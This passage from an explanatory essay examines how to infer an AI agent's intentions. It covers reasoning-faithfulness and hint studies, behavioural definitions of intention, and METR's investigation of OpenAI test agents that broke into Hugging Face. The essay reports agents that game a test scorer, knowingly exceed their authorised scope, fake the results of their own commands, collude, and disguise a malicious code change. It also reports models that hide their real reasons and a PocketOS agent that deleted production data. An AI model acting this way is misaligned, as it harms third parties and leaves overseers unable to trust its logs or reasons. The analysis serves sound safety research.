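The swapping experiment and the hint studies measure different things. Mouseli and Moayedi changed the reasoning and checked whether the action followed it. In the hint studies, researchers changed the question and checked whether the model mentioned the change. A hint can influence the reasoning the model writes, and that reasoning can determine the answer, without the model mentioning the hint.

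Suppose ministers who want to tax sugary drinks circulate a memo about obesity, and it persuades parliament to vote for the tax. The memo helps to cause the vote, but it doesn't mention that the ministers wrote it because of the shares they own.

*Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint could influence a model's reasoning. It might lead the model to write a step it would otherwise have rejected as plainly wrong, or it might slightly bias many steps. The effect might come early, when the model frames the question, or late, when it weighs the evidence. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by having the model redo the rest of its reasoning many times from different points and seeing where the likely answer changes.

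Davidson required that a reason cause the act, and Qwen3-8B's reasoning comes close to meeting that requirement. Changing whether a file was locked changed the model's written reasoning, and changing the reasoning changed the command. But when Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock in the finished reasoning, the command changed in only one pair. The reasoning already contained the model's conclusion about what to do, and the command seems to follow that conclusion. Similarly, if Larry has decided to visit Gus, he will still go if someone alters his note of why he is going. The belief about the lock could therefore have caused the decision, even though editing the statements about it afterwards made little difference.

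A model that picks an answer because of a hint and then writes an argument for it is more like Larry citing the soda, a good reason but not the one he acted on. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) makes a similar point in epistemological terms by asking for a "basing relation" between an explanation and an action. In his experiments on compiler optimisation and the tuning of training settings, language models sometimes chose actions that worked but misidentified why, and sometimes diagnosed a problem correctly but failed to fix it. Their explanations were coherent in both situations.

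Bratman requires a plan to settle later choices, which is harder over a series of actions. Mouseli and Moayedi removed the earlier reasoning from Qwen3-8B's context before each turn, and over eight turns the model broke the rule about as rarely as it did with that reasoning available. An agent that works everything out again each turn isn't relying on a settled plan. But over sixteen turns, keeping all the earlier reasoning reduced violations from 4.6% to 1.7%.

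Earlier notes could also have too much influence. In 75 test cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the file then became locked. Without fresh reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 31 cases when it had its notes and in 10 when the notes were removed. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21. These notes recorded facts, not plans, but a good planner also has to notice when the facts behind a plan change, and the agent did so only some of the time.

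### Reasons given before and after

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, compared the reasoning before an answer with the explanation after it. They asked three open models for 50 kinds of list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the scientists. They then planted a sentence in the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out. The reason given was either "extreme", hatred of humans, or "plausible", for example that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

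| Model | Still listed the item (extreme reason) | Still listed the item (plausible reason) | Admitted the extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without a planted sentence, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so the sentences had a large effect. But the models mostly explained the omission with unrelated reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Someone who had read the reasoning would have known why Einstein was missing, but asking the model would usually have misled them.

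The true rates of admission are probably somewhat higher than these. The experimenters asked their question after all 30,000 answers with a planted sentence, including those that still listed the item, where the question made no sense. They also counted an admission only if the model treated the planted reason as its own, so they apparently would not have counted a model that correctly said someone else had put the sentence there.

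Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence, partly because activity associated with deception and sycophancy rose while the models gave their false explanations. Qwen3-235B admitted the plausible reason about four times as often as the extreme one, which fits the idea that it avoids reasons that sound bad, as Malle's schoolboy does with his teachers. But developers train models not to produce hateful text, and this training could make the model give the extreme reason less often even if it wasn't trying to hide anything.

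These results support a general preference for reasoning recorded before the act over explanations given afterward. The model writes the earlier reasoning before the outcome occurs, so it can't adjust that reasoning to fit what happened. The earlier reasoning can also influence the act, which a later explanation can't, and researchers can test that influence by changing the reasoning and running the model again. By the time someone asks for an explanation, the original reasoning may no longer be in the model's context. Qwen3's standard chat format, for example, removes it.

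Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers based part of the training reward on a monitor's assessment of the models' reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies. An investigator should therefore find out whether a model's developer trained it this way before relying on its written reasoning.

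If a full log of the PocketOS deletion contained a sentence of reasoning about staging, an investigator could edit that sentence and run the model again from there. The editing result from the locked-file experiment suggests that the investigator should also delete everything the model wrote after that sentence. Otherwise the model might carry out the decision it had already written down, and its belief about staging would look irrelevant even if the decision had depended on it.

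## Inferring an intention from behaviour alone

Investigators can't always edit a model's reasoning or look at its internal activity, because some systems never write any reasoning and developers may keep a model's internals private. But investigators can often change a system's circumstances and watch what it does. Several researchers have tried to define intention so that this kind of evidence is enough to detect it.

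### If the outcome were going to happen anyway

The most developed of these definitions goes back to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, they hold that an agent intends an outcome when it would have acted differently if its action had made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. To work out what the agent would have done, they assume that it picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value to the agent of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

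In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In a second version, called "loop", the side track rejoins the main one, so pulling the lever saves the five only because the trolley hits the man and stops. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop version.

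The rough definition separates the two cases. In the first, the bystander would pull the lever even if the man on the side track were going to die anyway, because pulling it saves the five. He therefore doesn't intend the man's death. In the loop version, the bystander would have no need to pull the lever if the trolley were going to hit the man and stop anyway. He therefore intends the collision as a means to saving the five.

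Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refine this idea and apply it to AI systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They define the intention with which an agent acts, as distinct from intentional action. Informally, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

The formal version uses a causal model, which is a diagram with equations that describe how the agent's decision and chance events affect outcomes, and how outcomes affect what the agent values. The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. The agent follows a policy π, a rule that determines what it does in each situation it might observe. It intentionally causes the outcomes *O* in setting *e* if three conditions hold:

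1. There is a set of outcome variables *Y* that includes *O*. Each variable in *Y* has its own set of settings *w*, and *e* belongs to the settings of every variable in *O*.
2. Among the policies the agent could have followed instead, there is an alternative π̂ for which `E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU_{Y_π|W}]`.
3. No smaller selection from these outcomes and settings satisfies the inequality.

A setting is one way all the chance factors could turn out. *U* is the set of things the agent values, Σ*U* is their total, and `E_π` is the average total when the agent follows π. *W* contains a set of settings for each outcome in *Y*. The subscript `Y_π|W` means that each outcome is fixed, in its own settings, at the value it would have had under π. The left side is the total the agent expects from its actual policy, and the right side is the total it would expect from the alternative policy if the outcomes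 in *Y* were fixed in this way.

The definition uses settings to avoid counting lucky outcomes as intended. Suppose a recommendation algorithm values only the time people spend watching, and some users fall asleep with the app running, which the algorithm can't cause. A sleeping user would "watch" under any policy, so the third condition removes that setting, and the algorithm doesn't intend the watching there. Ward and colleagues argue that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full definition gives the opposite result. It requires an intended outcome to be the best one possible for the agent, so if sleeping users produce the most watch time, it implies that the algorithm intends the watching only when users are asleep.

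### The parcel and the sleeping neighbour

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. Route A delivers a parcel, which is worth 10 to the robot, but wakes a neighbour, which is worth -1, for a total of 9. Route B does neither and is worth 0. Nothing is random, so there is only one setting. The policy π is "take A" and the alternative π̂ is "take B". To find out what the robot intends, we add outcomes of A to B and check whether B becomes worth at least 9.

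| What we guarantee on route B | Value of B | At least 9? | Smallest set that works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No | |
| The delivery | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The waking | −1 | No | |
| Both | 9 | Yes | No, the delivery is enough |

If the delivery were guaranteed, the robot would do better on B, so it intended to deliver the parcel. It would stay with A if only the waking were guaranteed, so the waking was a side effect. The last row shows why the definition needs its third condition. When both outcomes are guaranteed, B is worth the same as A and the inequality holds, so without that condition the waking would count as intended just because it accompanied the delivery.

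The definition allows sets of several outcomes because an agent can have several reasons. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, and no single benefit would have been enough. But suppose route A also passes a charging point worth 0.5. If no neighbour lives there, A is worth 10.5 and B with a guaranteed delivery is worth only 10, so under the definition the robot intends both to deliver and to charge. If the neighbour does live there, A is worth only 9.5, so a guaranteed delivery is enough to make B better, and charging counts as a side effect. Whether the robot intends to charge shouldn't depend on whether a neighbour lives on the route.

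The definition handles unlikely successes better. If a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die even with it, the surgeon still intends to save the patient under this definition. If it succeeds, it does so intentionally, as Pujols does when he gets a hit.

Ward and colleagues' definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it may not want to kill the passengers, and would plant the bomb even if they were going to die anyway. Under this definition, their deaths are a side effect, though the law can treat them as indirectly intended. The same is true of Anscombe's man at the pump if he knows about the poison but is only doing his job. So finding that an AI agent didn't directly intend some damage doesn't show that the agent was unaware of it or that it was an accident.

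### A video game and a banana

Applying the definition directly requires knowing what the agent values and believes, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. The investigator changes the environment so that the outcome will happen anyway, then checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended the outcome. This condition is written `Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_{Y_π|W})`, where *M* is the environment and Γ gives the policy the agent adopts in each version of it. The set of guaranteed outcomes must again be as small as possible. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions of the definition agree for an agent that finds the best policy after every change and keeps its old policy only when that policy is strictly better.

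They first applied this to published experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. The players were reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. One had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so it hadn't been running there to get the coin. A second agent had trained with coins in many places. It no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

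On ordinary levels, both agents run to the right and get the coin, so an observer who had seen only those levels couldn't have known that the agents had different aims. Ward and colleagues couldn't test every combination of outcomes, so for the first agent they showed only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason on its own.

They then tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. To guarantee an outcome, they added a sentence to the prompt. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

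In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user had mentioned bananas. If the user mentioned apples instead, it kept hinting. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana". By the same criterion, it also intended the user to say "monkey", as a means of getting them to say "banana".

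These demonstrations use single exchanges, and Ward and colleagues report no rates, though a model's replies vary from run to run. It is also unclear what counts as a change of policy. They looked for a difference in meaning, but GPT-4's reply about apples began by praising apples, so it differed in meaning from the first reply. They counted it as the same policy because GPT-4 was still trying to get the user to say "banana", but to judge that, they had to recognise the aim that the test was supposed to reveal.

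*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) offers a partial solution. It estimates what an agent would have done in a different situation by reasoning about a summary of the action rather than its exact tokens, then finds an action that fits the summary. If the summary were "hints at bananas", the reply about apples would count as unchanged, but someone still has to choose the summary.

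In one case, the behavioural definition gives a result that seems wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text with instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refused. Because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

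Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach bomb-making, just as Oedipus did not intend to strike his father. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, they say, the teaching may have been intentional.

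The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. An investigator could separate these effects by instead adding a sentence that names C-4 without guaranteeing anything, such as "I have no idea how C-4 is made". If GPT-4 refused that request too, the mention of C-4 would explain the refusal, and the original result would be no evidence of an intention to teach. Any test that changes a language model's circumstances by changing its prompt needs a control like this. For example, if the PocketOS investigators told the agent that someone had already fixed the credential mismatch, they should also try a sentence that mentions the mismatch without saying it has been fixed.

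### A car that hits a pedestrian

In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), Cano Córdoba presents a method meant for deciding, after an accident, whether an autonomous system caused the harm intentionally. Cano Córdoba uses it to assess how hard the system was working towards the harmful result, given what it could have done. The method extends a 2023 conference paper, *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*.

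The method compares three probabilities at each moment before the accident: the chance of a collision if the car does everything it can to cause one (*P*max), the chance if it does everything it can to avoid one (*P*min), and the chance given the car's actual programming (*P*). The difference between *P*max and *P*min is the car's agency, or how much its choices can change the chance of a collision. The "intention quotient" is (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min). If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, the agency is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.75. A quotient near 1 means the car drives almost as if it were trying to hit someone. To judge a whole sequence of events, Cano Córdoba averages the quotients, giving more weight to moments with more agency.

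He tested this on a simulated car that he had programmed to drive down a street and hit a pedestrian if it got the chance. A parked truck blocked the car's view and a puddle made the road slippery. In the collision he analysed, the car's quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18. This was weak evidence of intention, because a careful car might have hit the pedestrian too. He then kept the movements of the car and the pedestrian the same and varied the surroundings, for instance by removing the truck or drying the road. After 20 variations, the average quotient was 0.84 and the average agency was 0.50, which met the thresholds he had set for evidence of intention. He calls those thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and expects different uses to need different ones, much as criminal trials require more proof than civil ones.

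He also compared this car with two others in the same accident:

| How he programmed the car | Sequences analysed | Intention quotient | Agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To hit the pedestrian if possible | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| To ignore the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence either way |
| To drive cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

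The middle row is encouraging because the reckless car falls between the other two, and the method doesn't force it into either category. But Cano Córdoba wrote each car's purpose himself, so the results only show that the measure agrees with his design. He notes that a fuller validation would compare the measure's results with people's judgements. The method also needs an accurate model of everything relevant in the environment, and the agent's choice in every state. That is feasible for a simulated street with about 120,000 states, but would be much harder for a language model with access to a company's servers.

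The quotient can also fail to distinguish an aim from a side effect. If A and B are the delivery robot's only routes, A is the best way both to deliver the parcel and to wake the neighbour, so the quotient is 1 for both outcomes. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to add a quiet route that also delivers the parcel and see whether the robot takes it. Varying the surroundings, as Cano Córdoba does, helps only if some variations separate the aim from its side effects in this way.

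### Scoring how intentional a system is

Two other proposals measure how far a system behaves like an intentional agent in general. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test to help developers and regulators decide how closely to supervise a system. Evaluators would give the system a score from 0 to 4 for each of five qualities:

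- purpose, meaning that it pursues a stable objective
- foresight about consequences
- volition, meaning that it starts things nobody asked for
- commitment over time, including after interruptions
- coherence between its means, its ends and its explanations

The average places the system at one of five levels, and the top level requires at least 3.6. The main idea is that developers can lower the level if it is too high for the job, for example by giving the system less memory or letting it start fewer tasks on its own.

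Nobody has validated the test. Chiappetta and Mahari illustrate it with a hypothetical system that drafts contracts, which they score at about 3.0. Averaging the scores also lets one quality make up for the absence of another. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level. Yet Malle's participants thought that doing something intentionally requires believing that the behaviour will lead to the outcome, and persistence does not make up for lacking that belief. Scoring explanations for coherence is also risky, because a coherent explanation can be false.

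In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts start from neuroscientific studies of how people's intentional actions differ from their reactions. They translate five differences into information theory, the mathematics of how much we can learn about one thing from another. Their method requires only a record of events around the agent and a record of its actions.

| Feature | What they would measure | What they expect of intentional action |
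|---|---|---|
| Conflict | How uncertain the next action is, given current events | High uncertainty |
| Control | How far events made an action less likely that the agent took anyway | Several such events |
| Memory | How well past actions predict the next one | Well |
| Endogeny | How much any single event helps to predict the next action, given the last one | Hardly at all |
| Complexity | What events predict together but not separately | A great deal |

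The measure of control is log₂[*p*(action given the event) / *p*(action)]. Suppose a commuter normally walks straight on half the time, but only one time in eight when there is a banknote on the pavement. If she walks past a banknote, the measure is log₂(0.125/0.5), or −2 bits, and the negative sign means that she resisted a distraction. A simple example of complexity is a light that comes on only when exactly one of its two switches is up. We can work out whether the light is on from the positions of both switches, but neither position alone helps us predict it.

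No single feature is enough. Someone who picks actions by rolling a die shows plenty of conflict but no intention, so an action counts as intentional to the degree that all five features are present. Pandžić and colleagues haven't measured any real or simulated system yet, and only predict how simple artificial agents would score, from random ones to ones that plan ahead. Their prediction that random agents would score low on endogeny doesn't follow from their formula. No event helps to predict what a random agent will do, so it should meet the endogeny condition perfectly.

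Some ordinary intentional actions would score badly. A driver who stops at every red light does so on purpose and can say why, but a single event predicts her action almost perfectly. Pandžić and colleagues describe their approach as a move from Anscombe's "why?" to "how?", and this is also its main limitation, because even a perfect score wouldn't show what the agent was trying to achieve. The Functional Intentionality Test has the same limitation when applied to a particular act. Either measure could help to decide whether the PocketOS agent is the kind of system that has aims, but neither could show whether destroying the production data was one of them.

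### Alike in behaviour, different in reasons

In the parcel example, we knew what the robot valued. If we had seen only that it took route A, we could equally have supposed that it enjoyed waking people and didn't care about parcels. The behavioural test addresses this problem by collecting more choices, but Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it still assumes the agent sees the situation as the observer does.

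Cano Córdoba gives an example where that assumption fails. A car's camera misreads 30 km/h speed limits as 80, so the car accelerates to 80 in those zones. By his measure, the car shows evidence of speeding intentionally, though it is trying to keep to the limit. He thinks the measure is still useful for accountability, because to other road users the faulty car is "functionally equivalent" to one that speeds on purpose. But the two cars behave alike only while they depend on the camera. If they received the correct limit by radio, the faulty car would slow down and the other wouldn't.

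Intended and unintended acts are harder to separate in cases like Davidson's climber, who loosens his grip because the thought of being rid of the other man unnerves him. If he had known that a rescuer was about to take the man's weight, he would have had nothing to be unnerved about, and his hand would have stayed closed. His behaviour changes when the outcome is guaranteed, so on the behavioural definition he intended to get rid of the man, just as a climber who let go on purpose did. The definition treats whatever an agent does as a decision, so it can't exclude movements that a desire causes in the wrong way. To tell the two climbers apart, an investigator would also need to check whether the climber's hand adjusts to a sticky rope.

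Larry's trip to the barber raises a different problem. Suppose that a haircut is worth 10 to him, a soda is worth 3 and the trip itself is worth -2, so going is worth 11. Staying at home would be worth 10 if someone brought him only a free haircut, and 3 if someone brought him only a soda. Staying is at least as good as going only if he gets both, so by Ward and colleagues' definition he intended to get both. But in Davidson's story, Larry's wish for a soda played no part in his decision to go. The definition can't account for a reason that an agent has but doesn't act on, because it assumes that the agent weighs everything it values.

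We could test the real Larry by offering him a free haircut at home. If he stays home, the soda probably wasn't drawing him to the shop. If he goes to the shop anyway, we still won't know whether the soda was one of his reasons all along or he thought of it only once he no longer needed a haircut.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same difficulty with causes. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle. If she hadn't, Billy would have thrown his and broken it anyway, but her throw still caused the bottle to break. They solve this by asking what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown and Billy had still done nothing, as he actually did. To do the same for Larry, we would have to remove his need for a haircut while making sure that he still didn't think of the soda. That means intervening in his thinking as well as his circumstances.

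Dennett would say that if two Larrys would act and speak alike in every circumstance, there is no further fact to find. Davidson would say that their trips had different causes, since the thought of the soda helped bring about one and not the other. Dennett's answer is good enough for predicting what an agent will do next. But someone who asks why an agent deleted a particular database wants to know what led to that deletion, and it would be wrong to answer with a reason that would have led to it only if the actual reason had been absent.

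We can't directly change Larry's thoughts, but researchers have done something similar with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They suppressed the rhyme it had planned and left the poem's first line unchanged. An investigator with that kind of access to the PocketOS agent could suppress whatever represents the credential mismatch just before the deletion command, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the model still writes the command.

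## Reading the motives of the agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI investigated and also brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They couldn't run the model responsible for most of the attack, so they had to infer its motives from records.

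METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how a cybersecurity test was scored. The motive had at first seemed to be theft, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the agents as breaking in to steal solutions to the test.

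### Agents that already had the answers

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent must use that weakness to get a secret string called a flag. This is impossible in an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to generate the flag for any task.

The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't got its flag in the intended way. So instead of simply submitting the flags, they set out to fool or tamper with the scorer, and hoped to find clues about it in the records of other test runs stored on Hugging Face.

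The best evidence for METR's conclusion is that the agents already had the flags. An agent that can generate every answer has no need to steal an answer key, yet hundreds of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. This was in effect the kind of test that Ward and colleagues propose, in which an outcome is already guaranteed and the observer sees whether the agent carries on. But the agents might still have wanted a worked solution that used the permitted weakness, since that would have satisfied the scorer they imagined. Many were already very confident that no such solution existed for their task, though others may not have been.

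Later events are weaker evidence. Activity against Hugging Face fell after the break-in produced nothing useful about the scorer, as we would expect if METR is right. However, many agents had also stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs. One leading coordinator seemed to lose interest once other agents found no link between Hugging Face and the test programs, but its record ends shortly afterwards.

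### Counting the reasons

METR had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the reading. To study motives, they had it examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment and label every reason each agent expressed.

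| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
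| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model then picked a main motive for each agent. It chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR considers these two motives hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's record for the solution in it or for what it revealed about scoring. For example, one agent wrote of retrieving "prior agents' hidden logs for exact task" and also hoped to "help broader ecosystem". This agent was the first to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and it then coordinated much of the attack. METR quotes it to show that many of the agents had no clear idea how the attack would help.

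The finding therefore describes a tendency among the agents and doesn't establish why any particular one joined. METR is cautious even about the tendency, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer and that the investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail. It gives no procedure for weighing what agents wrote against what they did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood investigator, says that the reasons for joining came from the agents' written reasoning.

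GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the attacking agents ran on it. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled the change as diagnostics. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR warns that its own account of the agents' reasoning may therefore be too charitable.

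Readers raised the same objection in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Some also objected that OpenAI could remove material from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

### Reasoning left alone, actions faked

The evidence is still much better than in the PocketOS case, because these agents wrote their reasons before or during the attack, while the PocketOS agent explained itself only after the damage. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model, as the hint experiments showed, but two facts suggest that these agents weren't trying to make theirs look good. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, so they had less opportunity to learn to do this. METR also searched for agents manipulating their reasoning to fool the scorer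 and found none.

The agents falsified the record of their actions but apparently left their reasoning alone. They developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, and at least 96 transcripts contain faked results. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, though it can't rule out subtler ones. The tampering matters because investigators would normally trust a log of actions more than an agent's account of its reasons.

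METR doesn't report that anyone questioned the agents afterwards. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but METR doesn't mention asking it why it had taken part. The lack of interviews may not matter much, since a copy of either model could have put together a plausible answer from the transcript.

Losing access to the main model matters more. With access, investigators could have restarted some agents from just before the attack, told them exactly how the scorer worked, and seen whether they still attacked Hugging Face. If METR is right about the motive, many of them should not have attacked.

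The scorer the agents feared didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated. One LessWrong reader called their belief "confabulated". Another pointed out that ExploitGym's published code does penalise flags obtained by an unintended route, so the belief was a reasonable inference that turned out to be wrong. It was also on record before the attack, so the agents hadn't invented it later to explain themselves. Their belief was still their reason for acting even though it was false, as Othello's was.

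### What was deliberate about the attack

OpenAI's technical report calls the models' actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of trying to solve the test. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, also calls the attack accidental. These words are accurate if they mean that nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. They don't establish what the agents intended, and "byproduct" is misleading if it suggests that the agents got into Hugging Face while aiming at something else.

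Most of the agents METR studied broke into Hugging Face to find out about the scorer. A person who picks a lock to read a document in a room enters the room intentionally, even if she only cares about the document. The agents searched for working login details, uploaded a dataset designed to make a server disclose its files, and tried other routes when these failed. If the agents could act intentionally at all, they entered another company's systems intentionally.

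METR found evidence against an early account in Fortune (2026), which said that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where HF stands for Hugging Face. Another weighed the attack being out of scope against "task impossible, peers doing it" and decided to continue. METR's general finding was that agents knew the attack was out of scope, but it based this on a search of only 10 to 30 transcripts, which can't show what each of the 700 agents knew.

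An agent that had noted the attack was out of scope couldn't reject the question "Why are you breaking the rules?" by saying it didn't know it was breaking them. But breaking the rules didn't serve its purpose, since it would have had the same reason to attack if OpenAI had permitted it. The rule-breaking was therefore a known side effect.

Philosophers disagree about whether people bring about known side effects intentionally. Bratman thinks they sometimes do, even without intending them. For example, a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear out her shoes may wear them out intentionally, even though this isn't part of her plan.

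There is less evidence that the agents meant to damage Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR describes one agent that could have restarted or deleted the company's machines but held back because of the ethical risk. Another agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. The agent that had found the login details and devised the malicious dataset vetoed this because it would have meant manipulating a real person. Such restraint was rare, but it shows that some agents treated certain harms as reasons to stop. One refused to take part after judging the uploads malicious.

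### A shared plan or the same idea 700 times

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the agents under the heading "They built an organization". If they did, we might attribute the attack to a shared intention. On Bratman's account, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it together, partly because the other intends it too, and by plans that fit together. All of this must also be common knowledge between them. They can have different reasons for wanting the house painted, but their plans don't fit together if one insists on painting it all red and the other all blue.

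Some small teams came close to this. One team had built an easier version of a test program and stored a copy that only one agent, its owner, was supposed to change. The copy disappeared and the owner didn't respond. A second agent had a spare but hesitated to break the rule about who could write to the store. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded the spare when nobody objected. When the owner came back, it thanked the second agent for taking over and held off making its own changes. Each agent adjusted its plans to the other's role in their shared project.

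Agents also took risks that made sense only as part of a group project. Before finishing, some left scripts running that would send the others information about the scorer. These agents would no longer be running when the information arrived, and a faulty script could make them fail their own task. One agent promised to carry out a risky experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it apparently decided to go ahead, though METR couldn't confirm that it did.

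The evidence is mixed on whether the agents shared a plan for the attack as a whole. Coordinators assigned agents to different parts of the work, and agents passed on login details and attack methods. But only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining, and only 21 mentioned helping others. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one model, and they had similar tasks and had read the same news. They could have reached the same decision without sharing a plan.

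METR recorded a clear example of such parallel conduct. One agent created a mailbox for messages from other agents, and about five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first. A third agent later looked at an existing mailbox and copied it. The mailboxes look like a shared convention, and only the agents' reasoning shows which ones were copied.

Coordination also broke down at times. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name, after which some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. The records therefore support shared intentions within particular teams, and perhaps a wider shared project of beating the scorer, but they don't establish that all 700 agents shared a single intention to attack Hugging Face.

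### Harm makes an act look intentional

Another heading in the Axios article, "They sacrificed their own", could make the agents sound ruthless. METR's transcripts show recruiters pressuring agents to risk their own tasks, but they also show agents weighing the risk and agreeing. One of them wrote, "Sacrifice rational." Both the words used to describe an act and its outcome can affect how deliberate or cruel it seems.

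Knobe's best-known experiment, also from 2003, shows how strong the effect of the outcome can be. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story about a company chairman. In the version half of them read, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. In the version the other half read, the programme helps the environment.

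Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had intentionally harmed the environment, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had intentionally helped it. His knowledge, indifference and aim are the same in both stories. Knobe found a similar gap with a story about a lieutenant whose order moves soldiers into or out of the line of fire. In that study, 77% called the harmful side effect intentional, while 30% said the same of the helpful one.

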